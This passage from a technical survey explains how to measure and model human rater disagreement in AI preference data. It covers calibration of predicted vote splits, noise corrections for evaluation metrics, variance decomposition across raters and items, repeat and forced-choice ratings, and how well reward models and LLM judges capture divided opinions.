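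In the unanimous world, a model that starts at 0.50 should jump to 1 after seeing one vote for A. In the divided world it should stay at 0.50. The size of the change gives an estimate of the model's squared error:

V = P(A) × (P(A after seeing one vote for A) − P(A))

The variance V is 0.25 in the unanimous world, where the model's forecast is off by 0.5, and zero in the divided world. On the mixture of 90/10 and 50/50 items, seeing one vote for A should raise the forecast from 0.70 to about 0.757, which gives a V of 0.04, the same variance as before.

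Johnson and colleagues call a model second-order calibrated if, for each group of items it can't tell apart, its predicted probability equals the average split and its predicted variance equals the variance of the splits. They prove that a model has this property if its predictions for pairs of votes are calibrated in the ordinary sense, and that every second-order calibrated model corresponds to one such pair predictor. A developer can therefore use pairs of votes to test predictions about splits without observing any split exactly.

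The variance also limits how many forecasts can be badly wrong. For any fraction β, at most a fraction β of the forecasts can miss the split by √(V/β) or more. If V is 0.0005, at least 95% of the forecasts are within ten percentage points of the split. This bound applies to the items as a group, so a developer cannot use it to identify which forecasts, up to 5% of them, miss by more.

To test the method, Johnson and colleagues used CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small pictures in ten categories, each with labels from at least 50 people. Models trained on two random labels per picture had to predict the shares for new pictures and estimate their own squared error. In a harder version, the researchers added categories to create more disagreement and scrambled the middle of each picture. The table gives the results for the better of their two pair-prediction models, with errors summed over the categories:

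| Method | Estimated error | Actual error | Estimated error, harder version | Actual error, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair prediction | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |
| Eight separately trained models | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Assuming that raters never disagree | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.682 | 0.161 |

One estimate of the error comes from how much the eight models differ from each other. It didn't change when the actual error almost tripled, presumably because models trained in the same way make many of the same mistakes. The estimate from pair prediction was close to the actual error both times.

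This result comes from pictures of frogs and trucks, so it may not carry over to chatbot answers. Predicting pairs was also harder in a test with written responses, where the model's confidence sometimes exceeded its theoretical maximum. Reward models have an advantage here because two votes between answers A and B have only three possible outcomes: both for A, both for B, or one each.

### Predicting the whole range of splits

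The variance only summarizes how the splits differ. Ahdritz and colleagues consider a model that predicts the full distribution of splits. Instead of 0.50, it might output "half of these items split 100/0 and half split 0/100". They call the model higher-order calibrated if, among all the items that receive the same output, the actual splits follow the predicted distribution.

Such a model comes with a guarantee about aleatoric uncertainty, the spread of votes that remains when the split is known. The model's estimate of this uncertainty equals the true average among the items with the same output. If the spread on one item is p(1 − p), then

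q(1 − q) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

The left side of the equation is the total uncertainty about one vote. On the right side, the average is aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance is epistemic, because it arises when the model doesn't distinguish items with different splits. The same equation measured the value of knowing the rater's identity, but here p varies between items instead of raters.

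The guarantee doesn't make the model informative. In the unanimous world, a model that gives every item the "half and half" output is perfectly higher-order calibrated, although its output doesn't show which items favour A. The output does accurately represent this uncertainty, which a developer could use when deciding which items people should review.

Since nobody observes the true splits, Ahdritz and colleagues define a version that a developer can test with k votes per item. A model is kth-order calibrated if it correctly predicts how often each possible vote count occurs. With k = 1 this is ordinary calibration, and with k = 2 it is calibrated pair prediction. They prove that a model with a kth-order error of ε has a higher-order error of at most

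ε + (number of options) / (2√k)

For two answers, the second term is 1/√k. The error adds up the gaps for both answers, so a term of 0.20 at 25 votes corresponds to a gap of ten percentage points in each answer's share. At 100 votes the gap is five points, and halving it always takes four times as many votes. The square root comes from sampling error, since the share of k random voters who choose an answer typically differs from the share in the whole pool by at most 1/(2√k).

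Some questions need far fewer votes. With k votes per item, a developer can estimate the averages of p, p² and so on up to the kth power. Two votes are therefore enough to estimate the average of p(1 − p), but they can leave much of the distribution's shape unknown. For example, half the items in one dataset might split 70/30 and the other half 30/70. In a second dataset, 84% of items might split 50/50, with 8% unanimous for one answer and 8% unanimous for the other. In both datasets, p has a mean of 0.50 and a variance of 0.04, so two votes per item can't distinguish them. Three votes can't either, because both distributions are symmetrical. With four votes, about 26% of items in the first dataset split two against two, compared with 32% in the second.

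Ahdritz and colleagues also experimented with CIFAR-10H. They trained a classifier on ordinary labels and sorted the pictures into 100 groups by its top label and its confidence. Using k labels per picture from half of the set, they estimated the distribution of splits in each group, and then checked the average entropy of those splits against the other half. The error fell steadily:

| Labels per picture | Average error in estimated entropy |
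|---|---|
| 1 | 0.501 |
| 2 | 0.307 |
| 5 | 0.158 |
| 10 | 0.088 |
| 50 | 0.026 |

The trend is clearer than the exact figures. The labels have an average entropy of 0.17, so a method that always answered zero should have an average error of 0.17 across all the pictures. The reported averages probably give extra weight to small groups of contested pictures. The last row also looks better than it should, because the researchers calculated the "true" splits from roughly 50 labels too.

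Two labels did no better here than eight separately trained models, whose error was 0.308. The measure put pairs at a disadvantage, because a small sample of votes tends to have lower entropy than the pool it comes from. The entropy of two votes is zero if they agree and 0.69 if they don't. On a 70/30 item they disagree 42% of the time, so their average entropy is 0.29, less than half of the true entropy of 0.61.

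### Correcting for too few votes

Sampling noise can also make a good forecast look bad. If an evaluator compares a forecast q with the share of A votes among k raters, the expected squared error is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)/k

The second term doesn't depend on the forecast. On a 70/30 item with three votes, a perfect forecast of 0.70 has an expected squared error of 0.07. A developer who didn't know about the noise might take the square root and conclude that the model typically misses the split by 26 percentage points. A model that misses by ten points would have an expected squared error of 0.08, only 0.01 higher than the perfect forecast.

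As Halpern and colleagues found for ensembles, the noise doesn't change which model is best, but it distorts comparisons between datasets with different numbers of votes per item. A model can appear to improve only because a new test set has five raters per item instead of three.

The noise also distorts descriptions of the raters. If every vote were a coin toss, the average majority among three raters would be 75%, and among four raters about 69%. The average majority of 74% in HelpSteer2, which has 3.5 votes per item, is therefore little more than chance would produce. (The comparison is rough, because it depends on how the researchers treated ties.)

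With at least two votes per item, an evaluator can remove the noise on average. If p̂ is the observed share of A votes, the corrected error is

(q − p̂)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(k − 1)

The correction subtracts 0.111 when three votes split two to one and nothing when they are unanimous. On 70/30 items, 63% of three-vote samples are split, so the average correction is 0.07, which is exactly the amount of noise.

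With two votes, the corrected error simplifies to (y₁ − q)(y₂ − q), where each y is 1 for a vote for A and 0 for a vote for B. Johnson and colleagues use this product to check a model's estimates of its own error, without assuming anything about how the splits are distributed. For a forecast of q = 0.70, the product is 0.09 if both raters choose A, −0.21 if they disagree, and 0.49 if both choose B. On a 70/30 item, these results have probabilities of 0.49, 0.42 and 0.09, so the product averages zero. With one vote, the correction would divide by zero, which is the problem of the two worlds described earlier.

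The corrected error for a single item can be negative, which makes no sense as an error, so only the average over many items is useful. That average can still be imprecise. With 1,000 items that split 70/30 and two votes on each, the average corrected error of a perfect forecast has an expected value of zero and a standard error of 0.0066. A typical miss of less than about 11 percentage points would be hard to distinguish from a perfect forecast.

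### Distances that reward false certainty

The correction works for squared error. Absolute distance behaves much worse when votes are few. With one vote per item, the expected distance between the forecast and the vote is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + (1 − 2p)q

This is a straight line in q, so its lowest point is always at one end. DistCE, the distance measure from Baan and colleagues, therefore gave an output of 1.00 a lower distance than the true split on a 70/30 item.

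More votes help, though not smoothly. The forecast with the lowest expected absolute distance is the median of the possible vote shares, which jumps around when the sample is small. For a 70/30 item:

| Votes per item | Expected squared error of a perfect forecast | Forecast with the lowest expected absolute distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.210 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.070 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.042 | 0.80 |
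| 10 | 0.021 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.70 |

Scoring by absolute distance favours a model that has learned nothing about these items when each item has two votes, and an overconfident model when each has five. Under squared error, the best forecast is 0.70 in every row.

DistCE is a total variation distance, a standard measure of the gap between two distributions, so the same caution applies whenever an evaluator computes that distance from a few votes. Halpern and colleagues mention absolute error and cross-entropy (the log loss averaged over the votes) as alternatives to squared error for defining pairwise calibration. Even with a few votes per item, the true split minimizes expected cross-entropy, but not expected absolute error.

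An evaluator also can't correct an estimate of the absolute distance |q − p| by subtracting the noise. Only polynomials in p of degree k or less have unbiased estimates from k votes, and |q − p| isn't a polynomial. The evaluator needs enough votes to make the noise small.

### What anonymous votes hide about the raters

Some facts stay hidden even with thousands of votes per item, if nobody recorded who cast them. A 70/30 split could arise in several ways:

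- Every rater is torn, and picks A with probability 0.70.
- Seventy per cent of raters always pick A, and the rest always pick B.
- Forty per cent of raters prefer A, and the rest have no preference but toss a coin because the form requires a choice.

In all three cases, a new rater votes for A with probability 0.70, so anonymous votes look the same. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) work out everything that such votes leave open in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* If raters without a preference choose at random, their share on a 70/30 item could be anything from zero to 60%. No test based on anonymous votes can reliably separate the possibilities. The difference matters because a developer might want to average away the disagreement in one case, personalise the chatbot in another, and ask further questions in the third.

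Asking the same people again provides some of the missing information. If p_j is the probability that rater j picks A, then

disagreement between raters − disagreement of raters with themselves = 2 × variance of p_j

Different raters disagree with each other 42% of the time in all three cases. Torn raters also contradict themselves 42% of the time, so the difference between the two rates is zero. Raters with fixed preferences never contradict themselves, so the difference is 42 percentage points. In the third case, the coin-tossers contradict themselves half of the time, so the overall rate of self-contradiction is 30% and the difference is 12 percentage points.

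Repeated votes can't measure indifference, though, because a rater who is torn evenly between A and B and a rater who doesn't care both choose at random, picking each about half the time. The form needs a "no preference" option to measure it. Saravanan and colleagues prove that a developer needs both kinds of data to recover the size of the preference for A, the stable disagreement and the share without a preference. Their experiments use only simulated raters who answer independently each time. Real people may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make their preferences look more stable than they are.

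Anonymous votes also don't show how one person's preferences fit together. Halpern and colleagues note that infinitely many mixtures of raters can produce the same split on every pair of answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes work by Chidambaram and colleagues showing that training on such votes can confuse the preferences of different groups in ways that no amount of similar data can correct. Raheja and Pochhi cite a related result that identifying types of raters requires rankings of at least three answers.

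Linked votes can supply part of such a ranking. When the same rater judges two pairs, a developer can distinguish between the two populations described in the discussion of ensembles. Both split 50/50 on every pair, but one is divided between the rankings A, B, C and C, B, A, while in the other all six orders are equally common. Everyone in the first population who prefers A to B also prefers B to C, while in the second only a third do. Keeping a code for each rater takes almost no extra effort and preserves this information, which extra anonymous votes on the same pairs would never reveal.

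### How many raters an evaluation needs

Three to five raters per item is common, but for many standard measures even five to ten are too few to compare two models reliably, according to *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2026). Raters cost money, though, so each extra vote on an old item leaves the developer with one fewer for new items.

Suppose a developer can pay for 2,000 votes on items that split 70/30. For a perfect forecast, the corrected squared error has a standard error of 0.0066 with two votes on each of 1,000 items, and 0.0015 with twenty votes on each of 100 items. Concentrating the votes gives a more precise estimate here because the number of pairs of raters on an item grows roughly with the square of the number of votes. The advantage shrinks when the model's accuracy varies between items, since a sample of 100 items may not be representative.

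Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, study the same trade-off with real ratings. They say their earlier paper *Forest vs Tree*, which used five datasets, found that extra raters usually improved reliability more than extra items. A total of 1,000 ratings or fewer could be enough if each item had more than ten.

That earlier work treated the ratings on each item as independent of those on other items. But the same people rate many items, so a strict rater affects all of them. To see how much this matters, Pandita and colleagues repeatedly drew samples from existing datasets and compared two simulated models. One gave responses drawn from the human ratings, and the other did the same but with 30% of its responses altered at random. They then looked for the smallest number of ratings needed to detect a statistically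 significant difference between the models.

In the DICES dataset, 123 people all rated the same 350 conversations for safety. 1,000 ratings were enough for a measure that compares the full distribution of ratings. The best result came from 40 raters on each of 25 conversations when each conversation had new raters, and from 100 raters on each of 10 conversations when the raters stayed the same. Comparing only the most common rating took 5,000 ratings in both cases.

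The results differ for the toxicity ratings that Kumar and colleagues collected, where each group of raters judged a batch of 20 comments. Taking these batches into account raised the number of ratings needed for accuracy against the most common label from 500 to 2,500, but the best design still had only one rater per comment. For the distribution measure, it raised the total from 500 to 1,000 and the best number of raters per comment from 9 to 20.

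These figures describe the designs that did best in the simulations, not minimum requirements. The simulations also make small sets of items look better than they should, because Pandita and colleagues altered responses at random, which made the worse model about equally bad on every kind of conversation. A real model might do well on nine topics and badly on a tenth, and a test with ten conversations could easily miss that weakness, however many people rated them.

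## Whether disagreement is error or real difference

If 70 of 100 raters choose answer A and 30 choose B, the 30 may have misread something, they may want something different, or the prompt may allow two readings. The cause affects what a developer can predict. If the 30 votes are mistakes, raters who made no errors could still agree on one answer, and the split partly measures carelessness. If the votes express lasting preferences, each rater's vote is a clear target for prediction, but there may be no single answer that is right for all 100. If the prompt is ambiguous, there may be no right answer until someone clarifies it.

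Machine-learning researchers have often treated minority votes as noise. Plank (2022), in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation*, instead assumes that people usually give their best judgment and that several labels can be plausible. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all hold. Minority votes can be noise on one item and plausible judgments on another, so a developer needs evidence about where the variation comes from.

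### Dividing the variation into parts

Suppose a large group of raters decides whether each of many comments is offensive. Let p_ij be the probability that rater i calls comment j offensive on a random day, and let μ be the average of p_ij over all raters and comments. The variance of a single vote then has four parts:

μ(1 − μ) = item variance + rater variance + rater-by-item variance + within-rater variance

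Item variance measures how much comments differ in their share of "offensive" votes. Rater variance measures how much raters differ in general strictness. Rater-by-item variance covers stable opinions about particular comments that strictness doesn't explain, as when a lenient rater always objects to religious insults. Within-rater variance is the average of p_ij(1 − p_ij), the variation that remains when the same person judges the same comment again. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) uses similar components but adds them on an underlying scale and then converts the total into a probability.

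In a simple example, half the comments are insults and half merely contain swearing, while half the raters are strict and half are lenient. These are the probabilities of an "offensive" vote:

| | Strict raters | Lenient raters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Swearing | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The total variance is 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24. The average for each kind of comment differs from the overall average by 0.20, so the item variance is 0.20² = 0.04. The same is true for each kind of rater, so the rater variance is also 0.04. Adding the two effects would predict a probability of 1.00 for strict raters on insults, but the table has 0.90. All four predictions are off by 0.10, so the rater-by-item variance is 0.10² = 0.01. The within-rater variance is the remaining 0.15.

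Comments can differ even when all raters agree about each one, so item variance isn't disagreement. The other three parts of the variance add up to 0.20, so two raters disagree about a random comment 40% of the time. Three quarters of that disagreement comes from raters who would not always give the same answer to the same comment.

A developer with one vote per rater on each comment could not discover this. Each comment has many raters and each rater has judged many comments, so the developer can estimate the item variance and the rater variance. The remaining 0.16 could come from raters' inconsistency, their firm opinions about particular comments, or both. If every rater's opinions were fixed, and for any given insult 90% of strict raters always called it offensive while the other 10% never did, the votes would look the same, but the within-rater variance would be zero and the rater-by-item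 variance 0.16. To distinguish these cases, the developer has to ask the same raters about the same comments again. Raters would contradict themselves on 30% of repeats in the original example and on none if their opinions were fixed.

Many datasets don't allow even a partial analysis. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), preference datasets do not reliably identify the rater behind each vote and usually lack any measure of the rater's state at the time.

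The formula has no separate term for ambiguity because ambiguity can affect several of its terms. Chew and colleagues give the example "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", which leaves open whether the bird or the cage can talk. A rater who notices both readings may answer differently each time, which adds to the within-rater variance. A rater who notices only one will answer consistently but disagree with raters who noticed the other, which adds to the rater-by-item variance.

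Stability also doesn't show that a rater is right. In another of Chew and colleagues' examples, a rater without medical expertise twice marks as false the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of bone fractures. Asking this rater a third time would probably produce the same mistake.

### Reading the causes off the item

One way to look for causes is to have an expert examine the items on which raters disagreed. Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023), in *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, did this for tweets about Covid-19, the US presidential election and the Black Lives Matter movement. Five crowdworkers had labelled each tweet as offensive or not. A trained linguist then read 2,574 tweets with at least one dissenting vote and chose the most likely reason:

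| Main cause | Tweets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Subjectivity | 1,699 | 66.0% |
| Ambiguity | 503 | 19.5% |
| Missing information | 360 | 14.0% |
| Carelessness | 12 | 0.5% |

Subjectivity includes divisive political claims and swear words that offend only some people, as in "2nd wave about to be a bitch". Ambiguity includes sarcasm and metaphor. Missing information covers fragments such as "Wtaf, a farce in three parts:", where the rest of the thread would probably have helped.

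The linguist had to infer these causes from the tweets, because nobody asked the crowdworkers for their reasons. About 40% of the tweets fitted more than one cause, and the table includes only the first. A second linguist coded 200 of the tweets, and the two linguists agreed moderately (a kappa of 0.59).

The figure for carelessness is especially likely to be too low. The dataset's creators had already screened out unreliable workers, and the linguist could recognise a careless vote only when the label was plainly wrong. If a distracted rater clicks at random on a tweet that some people would find offensive, the vote looks like subjectivity. The proportions also depend on the task. Sandri and colleagues note that in natural language inference, the task in ChaosNLI, disagreement more often comes from words whose meaning is unclear.

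Some disagreements are too one-sided to be random errors. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues, 2023) describes 1,120 tweets about immigration and Brexit that six people judged for hate speech, three of them Muslim immigrants in the UK and three not. Whenever each group was unanimous and the two groups disagreed, the immigrants saw hate and the other three did not. Random errors should have produced some cases of the reverse. Three people cannot represent a community, but their votes on such tweets are predictable, and a developer who treated them as noise would lose that information.

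### Asking the same people again

Repeat ratings can reveal inconsistency that an expert reader would miss, but researchers seldom collect them. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, found only 56 papers that reported how often raters agreed with themselves, in an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing. In their own experiment, 16 crowdworkers judged 50 items in each of four tasks and did so again two weeks later. As before, the gap between the two rates of disagreement comes from stable differences between raters:

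| Task | Different raters disagree | Raters contradict themselves | Stable differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 31.7% | 25.6% | 6.1 points |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 36.4% | 30.8% | 5.6 points |
| Whether one statement follows from another | 41.4% | 27.4% | 14.0 points |
| Whether an expression refers to something | 23.8% | 19.5% | 4.3 points |
| All four | 33.3% | 25.8% | 7.5 points |

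By this estimate, stable differences account for less than a quarter of the disagreement. The offensive-language items came from the same collection of tweets that Sandri and colleagues coded. In that coding, the linguist attributed about two thirds of the disagreement to subjectivity. Both findings can be true, because a swear word near the limit of what someone tolerates might offend them one week and not the next. But a developer would learn much less about individual raters from such tweets than the word "subjectivity" suggests.

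The experiment was small, and Abercrombie and colleagues deliberately chose items on which earlier raters had disagreed. People are probably more consistent on ordinary items. The paper also reviews two earlier studies which found that consistency fell as the time between ratings grew, so repeating an item in the same session may mostly test memory.

People also change their minds about chatbot answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Ten participants judged 75 pairs again three days later and preferred the same answer in 51 (68.0%). They did so in 73.9% of pairs where their first preference had been strong and 58.6% where it had been slight, though with so few pairs that difference could be chance.

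This limits how well anyone could predict a known rater's vote. If the other 32% were all reversals, and raters have a usual answer to each pair, the formula that Gordon and colleagues used for slips implies that raters give their usual answer about 80% of the time. Even a perfect model of these raters would then predict at most about 80% of their votes. This figure is only a rough guide, because some raters may have moved to "about the same" instead of switching sides. The raters were judging answers to their own questions, so unfamiliarity with the subject probably doesn't explain the changes.

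Some tasks produce the opposite pattern. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters used a five-point scale to judge how similar two AI responses were, and later saw some pairs again in reverse order. No repeated rating moved by more than one point. Yet agreement between raters was low for similarity of meaning (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and higher for similarity of form (0.61). Raters seem to have had fairly steady but different ideas of what "similar" meant.

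*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the errors of inconsistent raters do not cancel out, and so distort the estimated split. People answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from cues in the question. Removing highly inconsistent raters from preference data flipped the majority's view of whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and shifted average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Collecting more votes from the same inconsistent raters would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the distortion.

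These changes don't prove that the remaining raters are right. Inconsistent raters may differ from the others in age, education or opinion, so removing them changes whose views the data represent. When the vote is close, removing almost any rater can flip the majority.

### Reviewers who judge each application once

Research funders also depend on judgments that vary from person to person. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 grant reviews from four Norwegian funders. After exclusions, they analysed 89,284 reviews by 3,974 reviewers, who had scored applications from 1 to 7. They measured how far each score was from the average for that application, and then looked for what explained the variation in that distance. Stable reviewer tendencies explained 3.1%, differences between applications 24.1% and differences between funders 17.0%.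 Most of the rest, 55.2%, remained unexplained. (The share for funders falls to 0.5% without one small funder that had only twelve reviewers.)

The 3.1% figure is a share of the variation in distances, not in the scores themselves. Suppose half of all reviewers always score one point too high, the other half always score one point too low, and each application gets one reviewer of each kind. Every score is then exactly one point from its application's average. Since the distance never varies, reviewers explain none of its variation, even though their stable habits cause all the disagreement.

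A separate calculation by Hesselberg and colleagues provides better evidence that strictness matters little. Adjusting the scores to remove each reviewer's general strictness or leniency reduced the average distance by only 0.009 points, or about 1.5%. Raj's results on the PRISM data suggest that strictness matters more for ratings of chatbots.

The unexplained 55.2% may not be random error. Hesselberg and colleagues use two terms from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book *Noise*: "pattern noise" (rater-by-item variance) is a judge's particular reaction to a particular case, and "occasion noise" (within-rater variance) is what would change on another day. The study has nearly 90,000 scores but no repeat reviews, so it cannot separate the two. The ten people who judged chatbot answers twice provided at least some evidence for doing so.

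Disagreement does not necessarily come from a lack of knowledge. Reviewers chosen for their expertise in a funding application's subject disagreed about 15% more than expected from the average. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Experts may notice debatable points that others miss, or funders may send them the most difficult applications.

### Explaining, checking and discussing labels

A repeat vote can show that someone changed their mind, but not whether they had made a mistake. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) therefore asked raters to give their reasons. Three computational linguistics students and one of the researchers labelled 500 items from ChaosNLI. They could choose more than one label, and wrote a sentence to explain each choice. At least a month later, they saw everyone's labels and explanations, including their own, without names, and judged whether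 each explanation made sense for its label. If raters no longer accepted one of their own explanations, the researchers counted it as invalid.

One item began with the premise that newspaper inserts "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece". The raters had to decide whether it followed that the inserts can cost as much as $5. One chose "yes", one chose "no" and two chose "the text doesn't settle it". On review, the raters who had chosen "yes" and "no" both rejected their own explanations. That left only "the text doesn't settle it", so the initial three-way disagreement came from mistakes.

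Across the dataset, raters still accepted 88.6% of their own explanations. The effect on the number of labels was larger:

| Labels that count | Average labels per item | Agreement between raters (Krippendorff's alpha) |
|---|---|---|
| All original labels | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Those their own authors still accept | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Those at least two of the other three raters accept | 1.28 | 0.69 |

If every item had one undisputed label, the average number of labels per item would be 1.00. Having raters check their own work removed roughly a third of the labels above that baseline, and relying on their colleagues' judgments removed more than 60%. A good deal of variation remained after both checks, on items that earlier raters had also disagreed about.

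The test was lenient in one way, because a rater could find an explanation sensible without preferring its label. Raters also saw one another's reasons when they reviewed their own, so the test may have mixed those who noticed a mistake with those who were persuaded.

Chew and colleagues reanalysed these judgments and concluded that the task fits the idea of individual truths better than that of one shared truth, but the evidence is not very strong. If particular people read the sentences in their own ways, certain pairs of raters should accept each other's explanations unusually often. The estimated variance for such pairs was 0.23, compared with 0.94 for differences between items and 1.16 for how readily each rater accepted explanations in general. A rater who is hard to satisfy may still interpret the sentences as everyone else does. With only four raters, all the estimates about people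 are uncertain.

A rater can be confident in a label and still choose a different one later, so confidence is a poor substitute for a second rating. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), raters could choose more than one label, but 83% of responses contained just one. The paper infers that much of the variation lies between people who each have a clear view. However, Abercrombie and colleagues' raters contradicted themselves on 27.4% of similar items after two weeks.

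The raters in *VariErr NLI* never talked to each other. Discussion might reveal facts that one person had missed, but it can also produce agreement for bad reasons. Hesselberg and colleagues warn that panel members may defer to authority or stay close to the first opinion they hear. In a small example from Abercrombie and colleagues' study, two experts sorted the items into ambiguous, subjective and straightforward ones, often disagreed, and settled their differences in a discussion with a third researcher. The agreed categories had no significant relation to how often raters had disagreed or contradicted themselves.

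A better test is to give the same cases to several independent panels. Hesselberg and colleagues consider this the most direct test, but usually too expensive. Suppose ten panels discuss the tax item separately. If nine find the mistake in the polished answer A and choose B, the original 70% for A was probably a shared error. If five panels choose A and five choose B, the members of each panel have agreed with one another, but the panels together haven't settled the item. A developer who ran only one panel would see a unanimous choice either way.

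### Raters who would accept either option

All these methods assume that each vote reflects one opinion. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, study what happens when a rater finds more than one option reasonable but has to pick one. They contrast this "forced choice" with a "response set", in which the rater ticks every reasonable option. For a question with two options, such as whether a comment is toxic,

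share choosing "toxic" = share accepting only "toxic" + s × share accepting both

where s is the fraction of people accepting both who pick "toxic" when forced to choose. A forced-choice survey reveals only the left side of this equation. Two pools can therefore have the same split and very different opinions:

| | Pool 1 | Pool 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only "toxic" | 30% | 10% |
| Accept both | 0% | 40% |
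| Accept only "not toxic" | 70% | 50% |
| Choose "toxic" when forced (s = 0.5) | 30% | 30% |
| Accept "toxic" as a reasonable answer | 30% | 50% |

A website that hides comments when at least half of its raters could reasonably call them toxic would hide this comment for Pool 2 and leave it up for Pool 1. Collecting more forced votes wouldn't help the website tell the pools apart. Guerdan and colleagues prove that even if raters never make mistakes, forced choices reveal the response sets only when the form has an option for every set. Here, adding a "maybe" option for people who accept both answers would be enough.

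Forced-choice votes don't record which other answers a person would have accepted, and this missing information can change which LLM judge a developer selects. Guerdan and colleagues compared five language models as judges of toxicity on a public set of online comments with forced-choice human votes. They tried different assumptions about how many people who had not chosen "toxic" would also have accepted it, then checked how often each judge's decision to hide or allow a comment matched the one the human pool would have made.

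If none of those people would have accepted "toxic", Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best judge and matched the pool's decisions on 61% of comments, while Mistral Small matched 6%. If 30% of them would have accepted it, Claude matched 55% and Mistral Small 84%. Claude still agreed most often with the label that most people had chosen, so a developer who used that standard would have selected a judge that performed about 34% worse than the best available. If 40% would have accepted it, Mistral Small matched every decision and Claude matched 42%.

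Nobody knows which assumption is correct for these comments, so the 34% is a possible loss, not a measured one. The models are also old, but the reversal doesn't depend on their ability, because the comments and recorded votes stayed the same and only the assumption about unrecorded opinions changed.

In simulations, collecting one rating per item on a form with all the necessary options led to the selection of LLM judges as good as those selected with three ratings per item on a forced-choice form. Random mistakes by raters usually mattered less than how people chose between two acceptable options. Mistakes affected only the human ratings, whereas both people and LLM judges could be forced to choose, and they could lean in opposite directions.

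Preference data also need an option besides choosing one answer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants could choose "about the same" and did so in 148 of the 821 comparisons that passed quality checks, or 18%. A forced choice would have recorded each of these as a vote for one answer. "About the same" still doesn't show whether both answers were good or both were bad, so a developer who wants to know which answers people would accept has to ask about each one separately.

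## How well reward models and AI judges predict human disagreement

A reward model that tracked how raters split over a pair of answers would output a probability of about 0.50 when they were evenly divided and near 0 or 1 when they agreed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Diverging Preferences* that standard reward models cannot distinguish these two kinds of pair. They obtained the individual votes behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two preference datasets whose creators had published only combined labels. They counted a pair as divided if raters disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them felt strongly. By that definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divided.

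The researchers read samples of the divided pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. The columns add up to more than 100% because a pair can have several causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
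| Technical difficulty of the answer | 10% | 10% |
| Refusing for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusing for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than rater mistakes, but the table only partly supports this. The researchers inferred the causes from the text and agreed with each other moderately (a kappa of about 0.59). Without repeat votes, they could not tell a lasting taste for short answers from a passing one. About a quarter of HelpSteer2's divided pairs involve errors in an answer, so some of those pairs probably have a correct verdict that some raters missed.

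### One score or a range of scores

Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models detect these divisions by training several from Llama 3 8B and evaluating them on 500 unseen pairs from each dataset. They trained the standard Bradley–Terry model twice, once on majority labels and once on every vote.

Their alternative model outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each answer's reward, so the gap between two answers' rewards follows a normal distribution. A gap between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong preference. Training adjusts the outputs until the predicted shares of ties, slight preferences and strong preferences fit the raters' responses.

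Suppose two pairs of answers both have an average gap of zero, but the gap's standard deviation is 1 for the first pair and 3 for the second. For the first pair, the model predicts that 38% of raters will call it a tie and 13% will strongly prefer one answer or the other. For the second, it predicts 13% ties and 62% strong preferences. A Bradley–Terry model would output 0.50 for both pairs, so it could not distinguish raters who have no strong preference from raters who strongly disagree with each other.

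| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, every vote | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Predicted shares of ratings from 1 to 5 | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

Accuracy here is the share of individual votes in which the rater chose the higher-scoring answer. AUROC (also called ROC AUC) measures one feature of the split, which is how reliably the model ranks strongly divided pairs as more divisive than pairs on which raters agreed. Random guessing also gives 0.50 on this measure. For the Bradley–Terry models, a small gap in scores served as the sign of a divided pair, and it worked slightly worse than guessing. Two much larger public reward models did no better, at 0.494 and 0.400.

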